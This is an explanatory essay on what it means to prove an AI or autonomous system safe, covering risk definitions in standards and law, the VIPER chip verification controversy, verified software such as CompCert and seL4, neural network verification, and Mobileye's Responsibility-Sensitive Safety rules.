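# What counts as proof that an AI or autonomous system is safe

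## What "safe" and "proof" can mean

A person who says "this robotaxi is safe" may be making any of four claims. An engineer may mean that the braking software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. A statistician more likely means that the car's rate of fatal crashes is below a certain number, with 95% confidence. The company that runs the car usually means that it crashes less often than human drivers do. A safety assessor may mean that a reviewer examined the whole argument for the car's safety and found no unanswered objections.

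One of these claims can be true while another is false or unproven. A car with faultless braking software can still hit a pedestrian its cameras miss, and a fleet can crash less than human drivers over its first few million miles while fatal crashes remain too rare for a confident estimate of their rate. Developers therefore tend to make several of the claims at once. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), lists twelve criteria that the American robotaxi company applies before it releases a new version of its driving system. For one criterion, engineers attach explicit checks to every written requirement, and for another, they compare predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark. The paper contains no numerical targets, because Favarò and colleagues think industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to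 use.

The ambiguity has practical consequences. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a manufacturer in Europe needs approval before it can sell an automated car, so the wording of a regulation determines what the manufacturer has to show. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *How safe is safe enough?* (Axios, April 2025) reported that, without federal rules on autonomy, they also decided for themselves when "safe" was "safe enough". Developers of AI models make the same kinds of claims. A typical one, from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is that a model cannot perform some harmful task.

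### Risk, and freedom from it

Engineers define "safe" in terms of hazard and risk. A hazard is a state of a system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a wet staircase or a robotaxi that brakes too late. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a statement of risk needs both. For example, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *ALARP "at a glance"* that a worker in Great Britain has a less than one in 100,000 risk of a fatal accident at work each year.

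Nolte and colleagues break down the probability of harm using the example of a car that could hit a pedestrian. The hazard is latent while nobody is near the car, so the probability depends on how often the car misbehaves, how much of its time it spends where a pedestrian could be in the way, and how often somebody or something can still prevent the collision. A company can lower the risk by changing any of these factors, for example by keeping its cars off certain streets.

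No working car is free of risk, so technical definitions of safety concern the risk that remains. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, limits this to risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, uses "tolerable" instead of "acceptable", treats the two as synonyms, and describes a tolerable risk as one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". That level can change, and the guide calls for a review when new technology makes improvements affordable. It also warns that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and recommends writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety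 helmet".

Carmakers use the definition in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, "absence of unreasonable risk". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out a chain of definitions in which unreasonable risk is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The scope of the definition matters more than the choice between "unreasonable" and "unacceptable". ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury to people, which excludes property damage, and it covers only hazards caused by a malfunction. Carmakers also tend to check hazards one at a time, and the standard doesn't require them to add up the risks. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, covers the vehicle's overall risk and counts damage to property, animals and the environment as loss.

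European law defines "absence of unreasonable risk" differently. United Nations Regulation 157 and the EU's implementing regulation on automated vehicles both require it, but they treat a risk as unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". A regulator using this definition therefore wants a comparison with a human driver, while an engineer using ISO 26262 considers what society will accept. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, gives the phrase a third, weaker meaning, that a car is not dangerous enough for a recall, much as "non-toxic" is a weaker claim than "edible".

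British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than to a fixed level. Under the Court of Appeal's test in Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may stop only when that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when the burden outweighs the benefits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the example that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. HSE also accepts that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, so two factories with quite different risks can both comply.

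Positive risk balance is the criterion that an automated system must cause less harm overall than the humans it replaces. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed, held that a state may license such systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Others ask for slightly less. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, explains positive risk balance as a risk "no worse than" that of a human-driven vehicle, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 asks for safety equivalent to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers. Germany's implementing regulation manages to contain both versions, as Nolte and colleagues found: in one clause, a risk no greater than is typical of local traffic will do, while another demands more safety than human-driven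 vehicles provide. (Koopman and Widen object that a comparable human baseline is hard to establish in the first place.)

The same car can meet one definition of safety and fail another. Suppose a robotaxi crashes half as often as human drivers, and a cheap extra sensor would halve its crashes again. The robotaxi has a positive risk balance, but its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable until the company fits the sensor.

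### Verification and validation

Verification checks a system against its specification. Validation checks that the specification and the finished system suit the system's real use. Koopman and Widen describe an American recall of a driving automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, in breach of traffic law, because its developers had programmed it to. If the specification allowed rolling stops, as it presumably did, the software would have passed verification even though the specification itself was at fault.

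Koopman and Widen find an unstated assumption in ISO 26262 that a system is safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases in which this assumption fails. In that standard, "insufficiency of specification" means gaps in the requirements, and "performance insufficiency" means technical limits, such as a sensor's failure to detect an object. Developers who follow it are supposed to find and close enough of the gaps before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that they always can, because public roads may have a very large number of hazards that each occur very rarely. Waymo's engineers count a requirement as verified once it passes its checks, and use data from driving and other methods to find requirements that need changing or are missing.

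Formal verification, the strictest kind, uses a mathematical proof to show that a model of a system satisfies its specification. Like other verification, it cannot establish that the specification for braking software, for example, lists the right things. Lee and colleagues note that developers train modern AI models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, without fully specifying how the model should behave, and discover afterwards what it can do. This leaves a verifier with little to check the model against.

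### Four senses of proof

**Deductive proof** derives a conclusion from premises by steps that allow no exceptions. Applied to the braking software, it shows that the specification holds in every state the model can reach. A single reachable state that violates the specification refutes the theorem. A faulty step in the derivation invalidates the proof, though the theorem may still be true. A crash on the road doesn't necessarily do either, because the model may have assumed good brake pads when the car's were worn. A theorem can't be 90% proved, but one theorem may cover more of the car than another. The dispute over VIPER, a British microprocessor of the 1980s, was partly about how much of the chip a proof had covered.

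**Statistical proof** uses a sample to calculate a bound, such as an upper limit on a fleet's crash rate. A 95% confidence level means that if many companies collected data in the same way and each calculated a bound from its own data, about 95 in 100 of the bounds would be correct. It doesn't mean that one particular fleet's crash rate has a 95% chance of lying below its calculated bound. A company's claim can fail if new crashes push the calculated bound above the limit it claimed. It also fails if the test miles were easier than the miles to come, or if the company changed the software partway through. The strength of the proof depends on both the bound and the confidence level, and the same data support a tighter bound at lower confidence or a looser one at higher confidence. The claim that a fleet crashes less than human drivers is also statistical, and it compares two rates that both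 carry error.

**Argumentative proof** is what the safety assessor has in mind. It usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A defeater refutes the case by giving a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, such as an untreated hazard or bias among the people who wrote the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds a more aggressive way to look for defeaters, which is to build a counter-case that aims to refute the claim.

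It is unsettled whether an argument of this sort can be proved to a greater or lesser degree. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains that Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method of that name, regard the informal argument in a safety case as an approximation to a deductively valid proof. On that view, the argument is valid once its authors have resolved every defeater, and somebody must openly accept any remaining doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to write confidence as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x the number resolved. So 9|10 means that one doubt of ten is still open. The notation does not specify how much confidence each resolved doubt adds, and it counts trivial and grave doubts equally.

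Others would like an ordinary probability for the top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries to get one by applying Assurance 2.0 to arguments about frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The paper expresses uncertainty about whether the method can produce an absolute figure, but says its comparative judgements would still help people who have to decide on a release. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argue that no single measurement captures confidence, a position that *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates.

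**Legal proof** is evidence that satisfies a court or regulator to the standard the law sets. In most civil cases the claim has to be more likely true than false, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standards differ in strictness, but the verdict under each is yes or no. A claim fails if contrary evidence brings the case below the standard, or if the party with the burden of proof offers only inconclusive evidence. Under the ALARP test, the employer bears that burden and has to show that the money, time and effort needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

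A 95% confidence level describes how a procedure performs over many repetitions, while a court has to decide a single case, so it isn't another legal standard of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* summarises the reasons the legal scholar Laurence Tribe gave in 1971 for keeping such numbers out of trials. He feared that impressive figures would crowd out evidence that can't be quantified, and that convicting someone on a stated risk of error would wrongly suggest that the law punishes people despite a measured doubt.

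### The four parts of a safety claim

A safety claim has four parts: the system, the property it is said to have, the setting, and how confident the evidence allows anyone to be. The first two come from Lee and colleagues, who define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The setting appears in UL 4600, where the safety case concerns "a given application in a given environment". For an automated vehicle, much of the setting is its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Waymo's reviewers also specify the cities and the size of the fleet, since more cars produce more crashes at the same crash rate per mile. The four claims about the robotaxi differ in these parts.

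| Claim | System | Property | Setting | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The braking software meets its specification | A model of the software | Everything the specification requires | The conditions that the proof assumes | Complete, if the assumptions hold |
| The fatal crash rate is below a number | One driving system, across a fleet | Fatal crashes per mile | Conditions like those of the recorded miles | 95% |
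| It crashes less than human drivers | The fleet, against a human benchmark | The difference between two crash rates | Roads and conditions that both groups share | Depends on the error in both rates |
| A reviewer found no unanswered objection | The vehicle and its support operations | Acceptable safety, as the safety case defines it | The stated use and operational design domain | The reviewer's judgement |

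Disputes arise when one part is missing. In San Francisco, it was the property that "safe" referred to. Emergency responders there reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these had injured a person. If a company uses "safe" to mean few crashes and a fire chief uses it to mean that fire engines can get through, they can publicly disagree about whether the same fleet is safe and both be right.

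The setting is more easily left out of a safety claim. Nolte and colleagues observe that UN Regulation 157 takes human driving as the baseline but, unlike the EU regulation, doesn't tie it to the vehicle's operational design domain, so a manufacturer cannot tell which human driving to compare with. Koopman and Widen would deliberately remove the limit to a given environment from the definition of a safety case. A human pilot is supposed to stay out of extreme weather, but a driverless car has to detect on its own that it has left the conditions it was built for and then respond in an acceptably safe way. In their view, a claim limited to those conditions therefore leaves out part of what the car must do.

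Many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out. A test result from March may therefore be for a model that is no longer in use by June.

The German regulation does not make clear how sure a manufacturer must be that its vehicle is safe. Authorities must revoke a vehicle's permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, this requires certainty, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that it would prohibit automated vehicles altogether. Yet other passages accept that some collisions are unavoidable.

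## Proof that a chip, a program or a neural network meets its specification

Only mathematics offers the kind of certainty that the German regulation seems to require, and formal verification is an attempt to bring it to machines. Suppose an engineer wants a chip to add whole numbers. She writes a specification of this behavior in a logical language, then describes the chip's design in the same kind of language, for instance as a network of logic gates. That description is the model. The proof shows that the model produces the specified sum for every pair of numbers, and a factory then builds the physical chip from the design.

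A mathematical proof shows only that the model meets the specification. The designer still needs review, testing and measurement to check that the specification captures her intention and that the physical chip, which can overheat, behaves like the model. The proof is still worth having because testing alone isn't enough. Two 32-bit numbers form 2^64 possible pairs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

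### VIPER

In the 1980s a team at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER ("verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability"), which was meant to come with a proof that it met its specification. John Cullyer, who led the team, worried that computer faults would cause catastrophes. In 1986 a Cabinet Office advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be compulsory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

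The team kept VIPER simple, with few instructions and no interrupts, and the chip stopped when it detected an error. Even so, a direct proof that the logic gates met the specification was beyond the methods of the time, so the designers described the chip at four levels and planned to prove that each level matched the next.

The top level is a single function that takes the contents of the memory and registers and gives their contents after one instruction. The second level, the major-state machine, breaks each instruction into steps such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The third level, the block model, describes the main components, including the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit, which does the calculating. The bottom level is the gate-level design, from which manufacturers produce the chip.

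Cullyer and his colleague Clive Pygott wrote at the end of 1986 that they had used formal methods to prove that the gates conformed to the top level, but they also made clear that part of the chain was unfinished. Others soon dropped that qualification. The *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and Charter Technologies, a small English firm that licensed VIPER technology from the ministry, advertised a formal specification "and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

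Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was meanwhile working on the upper levels under a contract from RSRE. She used HOL, a theorem prover that produces theorems only by applying rules of inference to axioms and earlier theorems. Her first result, set out in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988), links the top level to the major-state machine. It states that if the major-state machine starts at the beginning of an instruction and runs until it returns to its starting point, the memory and visible registers will hold the values specified by the top-level function. The machine can take 24 routes through its steps, so the proof has 24 cases. In one case, a procedure call, the machine returns to its starting point after four steps.

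Cullyer had done a pencil-and-paper version of this proof in three weeks. Cohn's took six person-months and more than a million inferences, and it exposed mistakes that Cullyer's had missed. In one, the major-state machine checked whether the previous instruction, rather than the one it had just fetched, was legal. The chips did not have this fault, because the designers had created the major-state machine for the proof and the manufacturers didn't build from it.

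The theorem does not show that the arithmetic-logic unit computes correctly. Both levels use the same expression for the unit, so the proof does not depend on what that expression computes, and the theorem would hold even if the expression gave the wrong answer to every sum.

The block model does spell out the arithmetic, and Cohn had more trouble with it. The designers had supplied it partly as functions and partly as a drawing, so she had to combine the two into one formal description, and she guessed some of the connections from the names of the lines. Her first attempt had two line names swapped. She derived plausible results from the faulty description and noticed the mistake only later, while looking through it unsystematically. She eventually derived what the block model does for every kind of instruction, provided that nobody resets the chip partway through and the memory always responds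 in time, but she did not prove that these results match the top level. By May 1988, after more than seven million inference steps, she had concluded that finishing would take much more work for what she called a "dwindling research interest".

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn objects to two promotional texts. The first said that "the chip" had been proven to conform to its specification. Cohn treats this as perhaps just loose wording, since nobody can prove anything about a chip as such. An engineer can observe and measure a device, or prove things about a description of it, but cannot prove that the description accurately represents the device or the designers' intentions. The second text said that the gate-level design had been proven to conform. Cohn thinks this could be called false, because nobody had done a formal proof at or near that level.

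Her other objections concern what a correct proof leaves out. VIPER's top-level specification doesn't cover resetting the chip, so even a fully verified block design could reset wrongly, and the fault could end up in the silicon. She therefore wanted anyone who used the word "verified" to add at what level, for which behaviours and under which assumptions. She also guessed, though she said she had no expertise in reliability, that the correctness of an abstract design contributes rather little to a real system's safety compared with staff training, communication and mechanical parts.

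NASA commissioned an outside review from Computational Logic, a verification company in Austin, Texas. In the resulting *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) examined each link in the chain.

| Link | What had been done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Cohn's machine-checked proof | Any connection to the proofs lower down |
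| Top level to block model | Cohn's analysis of every kind of instruction | The proof that the results agree |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case, and a formal check of the whole arithmetic-logic unit |

The simulation relied on a method RSRE called "intelligent exhaustion". If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low whatever the other input is, so one test with the other input marked "unknown" replaces two. An engineer who chooses such patterns well can cover every case with far fewer tests. The method found errors in early gate designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But RSRE never proved that its patterns covered every case, and the arithmetic-logic unit was too big to test whole, so the team tested it in four-bit slices. The simulation and the proofs also used different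 languages, and people had translated between them by hand.

Brock and Hunt also found gaps in the specification. Its top level defines addition as an operation on strings of bits and does not cover signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it even to state the theorem that a VIPER program correctly adds 5 and −3. They concluded that VIPER had been "extensively simulated and informally checked", and that claims of formal verification were unfounded.

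The VIPER team largely accepted the review's verdict. Their agreement matters because Computational Logic was developing its own verified processor, which the review presents throughout as the better example, and that might otherwise be a reason to discount the verdict. Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft. John Kershaw, by then the project leader, acknowledged in a foreword to the review that Cohn's proof was incomplete and that more remained to be done.

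By this time VIPER was selling badly, mostly for reasons unrelated to its proof. MacKenzie reports that customers preferred microprocessors whose behaviour they already knew, including the bugs, and that VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses. One defence project and a signal system for Australian railway crossings used it. Charter brought a High Court case against the ministry in January 1991, and one of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER as proven. The ministry contested the case vigorously. Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so the court did not rule on what counts as a mathematical proof.

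The dispute was over whether the work done on the VIPER chips amounted to a proof; nobody had found a bug in them. After the litigation stopped, Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, made an argument that supported the ministry's side. He pointed out that if only a complete chain of formal inferences counts as proof, then most of mathematics is unproven, because mathematicians publish arguments that convince other mathematicians but leave out most of the steps. His point about mathematics is fair, but it only partly supports the claim that VIPER was proved. A mathematician who leaves out a step believes that a colleague could fill it in, but Cohn wrote that the block model's additions and subtractions were "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

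In April 1991 the ministry issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, on safety-critical software. The standard distinguishes "formal proof", where each formula follows from axioms or earlier formulae, from "rigorous argument", the kind that a scientific journal would send to reviewers. The ministry preferred formal proof for the most critical software but allowed exceptions.

### Whether a program can have a proof at all

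The arguments over VIPER partly repeated earlier ones. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, published in the main journal of American computer scientists. The paper starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Somebody has an idea for a proof and explains it to colleagues, who look for holes in it. Others simplify it, generalise it and use the result in their own work. Mathematicians trust a theorem that survives this for years, even though almost nobody writes out the full formal deduction.

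De Millo and colleagues argued that the verification of a program doesn't get this treatment, because it is too long and dull for anyone to want to hear about and has no use outside that program. A reader therefore has to accept it on faith or not accept it at all. De Millo and colleagues also made a practical objection, that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing, which makes verification hard to justify and manage.

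Some practitioners were delighted. Pomerantz (1979), in *Letter to the Editor*, wrote as a business computing manager that this was the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since 1973, and that it had explained why he needn't look for formal proofs of his programs. Verification researchers were less pleased. One replied that he didn't believe a general election should decide whether a theorem is correct. In a later comment on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Leslie Lamport credits the paper with some excellent observations, but complains that it left readers to choose between ignoring verification altogether and the most naive version of it. (He admits that the naive version had quite a few supporters.)

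Edsger Dijkstra, the best-known advocate of mathematical programming, called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", but he agreed with it that long formal proofs were unconvincing. He wanted short, elegant proofs that a person could understand.

VIPER offers some evidence for both machine checking and human scrutiny. Cullyer's proof relied on human readers, and it contained errors that only the machine-checked version exposed. But HOL could not have caught Cohn's swapped line names, because the derivation from the faulty description was valid. A person noticed the mistake by looking at the description. Machine checking seems to be better than human scrutiny at catching bad inferences, but worse at catching errors in what the proof starts from.

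The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is an abstract object about which people can prove theorems, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. Predicting what that process will do requires premises about how the hardware behaves, and these come from experience, as they do in physics. He concluded that even a complete proof cannot guarantee what a machine will do.

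Ten prominent researchers wrote to the journal to say it should never have published the article. They complained mainly that Fetzer had refuted a position no one in the field held, since everybody knew that a proof is about a model. This was true of people like Cohn, but not of vendors. Charter's brochure had offered a proof about "the chip" less than a year before Fetzer's article appeared. Kershaw sided with Fetzer in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's review, writing that strictly speaking nobody is justified in claiming a "proof" of any physical device.

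He also described how engineers can guard against breakdowns. RSRE had arranged for separate manufacturers to produce the chip from separate gate-level designs, so that a mistake in one production process would be unlikely to appear in the other. A later version, VIPER 1A, ran in pairs that halted if their results differed. These measures wouldn't help against a design fault that both chips share, but a proof can exclude that kind of fault.

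### What verified software has achieved

A better test of formal methods is how well finished proofs have held up. CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that the translated program behaves as the source program prescribes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and the compilers that most programmers use. Their tool generated random C programs, ran each one through several compilers, and looked for disagreements. It found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers. About six years of processor time turned up no wrongly translated code in the verified middle part of CompCert.

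They did find faults in CompCert outside the part that was proved correct. Some were in the code that reads in the source program, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Another was in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with a number too large for that field. The proof was valid, but only for the processor as described, without that limit.

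The other standard example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. Klein and colleagues, in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. Testing had found 16 defects in that code, and the proof found another 144. The team stated that the proof assumes the compiler and hardware work and that some hand-written assembly code and the start-up code are correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by extending the proof to the compiled program.

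The hardware assumption proved to be a problem in 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let one program infer another's secrets by timing the processor's work. seL4's proofs don't model time at that level of detail, so they could not rule out such leaks. As with VIPER's missing reset, the specification leaves out a behaviour of the real device.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools and, above all, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. The result supports the sceptics' warning that "verified" doesn't mean free of bugs. It also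 suggests that the proofs were effective where they applied, and that testers can focus on the parts the proofs don't cover.

Processor verification has advanced since VIPER. CHERIoT-Ibex is a small open-source processor with built-in memory protection, which Microsoft developed from a design by the company lowRISC. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* reports that engineers at Oxford, Cambridge and lowRISC have proved that, for any stream of instructions, the design performs the same memory operations as its formal specification. This claim is much better than "mathematically perfect" because it is specific about the property proved and the things compared. According to the University of Oxford, the work began as a third-year undergraduate's project. lowRISC has adapted the proof to the ordinary Ibex processor, which still goes through extensive conventional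 testing.

### Neural networks

Unlike a chip or a kernel, a neural network usually lacks a specification to verify it against. A model of the network is easy to get, because the network is already a mathematical function made of additions, multiplications and a simple non-linear step. The best-known verified networks come from a rare case where engineers had a specification.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, the angle between the two headings and both speeds to choose one of five pieces of advice: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn or "clear of conflict", which means do nothing. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for much aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each has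 300 neurons in its hidden layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One of the properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft. They proved this for all 42 networks they checked it on.

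Proving that a neural network meets its specification is hard because the number of cases to check can double with each added neuron. A common type of neuron, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In either case the output follows a linear rule, and a standard algorithm called simplex can solve large systems of linear constraints. But a network with 300 of these neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of "positive" and "zero", far too many to try one by one.

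Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the conditions and still produces the forbidden advice. It first runs simplex without requiring each neuron's input and output to follow the ReLU rule, then repairs the neurons that break the rule. It splits the problem into a neuron's two cases only if repairs keep failing. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. For some other properties, Reluplex did find counterexamples, and an engineer can inspect such an input and retrain the network.

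The theorem does not apply to an intruder at 2,000 feet, so another property would have to cover that case. It also does not establish that the five inputs are accurate. If the radar reports the wrong distance, the network can give bad advice and still satisfy every property that Katz and colleagues proved.

A less obvious gap is that many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round. MacKenzie describes a compound-interest problem for which four types of calculator gave four answers, from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18. Most computers now follow a common standard for rounding each operation, but the order of operations can still change the result. Adding a tiny number to a huge one may leave the huge one unchanged, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. Graphics chips and ordinary processors may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders.

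Differences caused by rounding are usually tiny, but an attacker can search for inputs where they matter. Jia and Rinard did this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They adjusted the brightness of pictures until a verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter an image classifier's answer. For some of these certified pictures, they then found a small change that did alter it. A verifier that accounts for rounding errors can avoid this problem for one particular implementation, but it needs more computation, and the guarantee may not hold if the network moves to different hardware.

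A self-driving car should meet a requirement such as "recognises every pedestrian", but no one knows how to write that as a specification. An image is a grid of numbers, so the specification would have to define exactly which grids show a pedestrian, including one in a wheelchair, behind a parked van or in a costume. Anyone who could write that rule would already have a perfect pedestrian detector and wouldn't need the network. Formal driving rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoid this problem by starting from the positions of other road users. Other methods are then needed to show that the car has perceived them correctly.

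Engineers who verify image networks usually try to prove only a limited property called *local robustness*. They pick an image x that the network labels correctly and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. This property can be stated exactly and sometimes proved, but it covers only x and its near-copies. If x shows a pedestrian, a photograph of the same pedestrian one step further to the left differs from x by more than ε in many pixels, so the proof does not cover it.

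Verifiers have nevertheless become much faster since Reluplex. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for each neuron, and if both limits are on the same side of zero, that neuron needs no splitting. The competition's problems have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons need splitting for the permitted inputs than on the number of parameters, and for a network the size of VGG16 the verifier can handle only very slight changes to an image. Large language models have up to hundreds of billions of parameters, and their users care about far larger differences between inputs than small changes in pixel brightness.

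### The cost of a proof

Formal verification is still rare outside a few critical systems, largely because it takes so much labour. The seL4 team estimated its total effort at about 20 person-years for a program that would fill perhaps 200 printed pages. AI models that write proofs could reduce this labour, and their unreliability matters less here than in most work because a proof checker like HOL rejects any step that doesn't follow. A bad proof wastes time, but it can't produce a false theorem unless the checker itself has a bug.

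Language models have done well in early tests of proof-writing. *AutoVerus* (2024) used them to write proofs for Rust programs and succeeded on more than 90% of 150 tasks, most of them short programs. *VeruSAGE* (2025) took 849 tasks from eight real verified systems, and its best combination of model and software completed over 80%. In both, people had already supplied the code and the specification, and in the real systems they had also divided the work into provable pieces. So the results show that writing the proofs is taking less human work, but they don't measure how much work it would take to verify a new kernel from scratch.

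Comparisons of proof length between finished systems can also mislead. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a blog post, reproduces a table from a peer-reviewed paper as an example of misleading statistics. The table lists 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4, and 10 and 7.5 for two newer systems. A shorter proof may establish less or cover a simpler program.

Making proofs easier to produce would not remove the need to check specifications. Someone would still have to notice that a top-level description leaves out the reset, or that a field holds only 16 bits. If an AI model also writes the specification, a developer has to guard against one that is easy to prove because it requires very little, since the proof checker will accept a valid proof of a weak specification.

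## Proof that behaviour is safe in a model of the world

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover only the advice the networks give. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how fast the drone can turn and what the intruder does next. An engineer who wants to prove that a system won't cause harm has to include such factors in a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. This makes the theorem more useful but also easier to get wrong, because traffic is much harder to describe than a network of logic gates.

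### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt for cars comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted an alternative to test mileage because they thought no company could drive its cars far enough to show that they were as safe as the public would demand.

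"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets out to prove that a car will never cause a crash. It doesn't try to prove that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it swerve into it, and the only way to rule that out is to stay off the road. The paper's rules are a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, and they amount to five instructions: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

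The first rule has the simplest theorem. Two cars are driving one behind the other, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating at that moment and keeps accelerating until it reacts, and only then does it brake. The smallest safe gap between the two cars is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, and the formula assumes that the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces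 the gap needed.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. If the reaction time is one second, the rear car covers 21.5 metres while reacting and 66.1 while braking, and the front car covers 25 while braking, so the gap has to be about 63 metres. A reaction time of half a second reduces the gap to about 43 metres.

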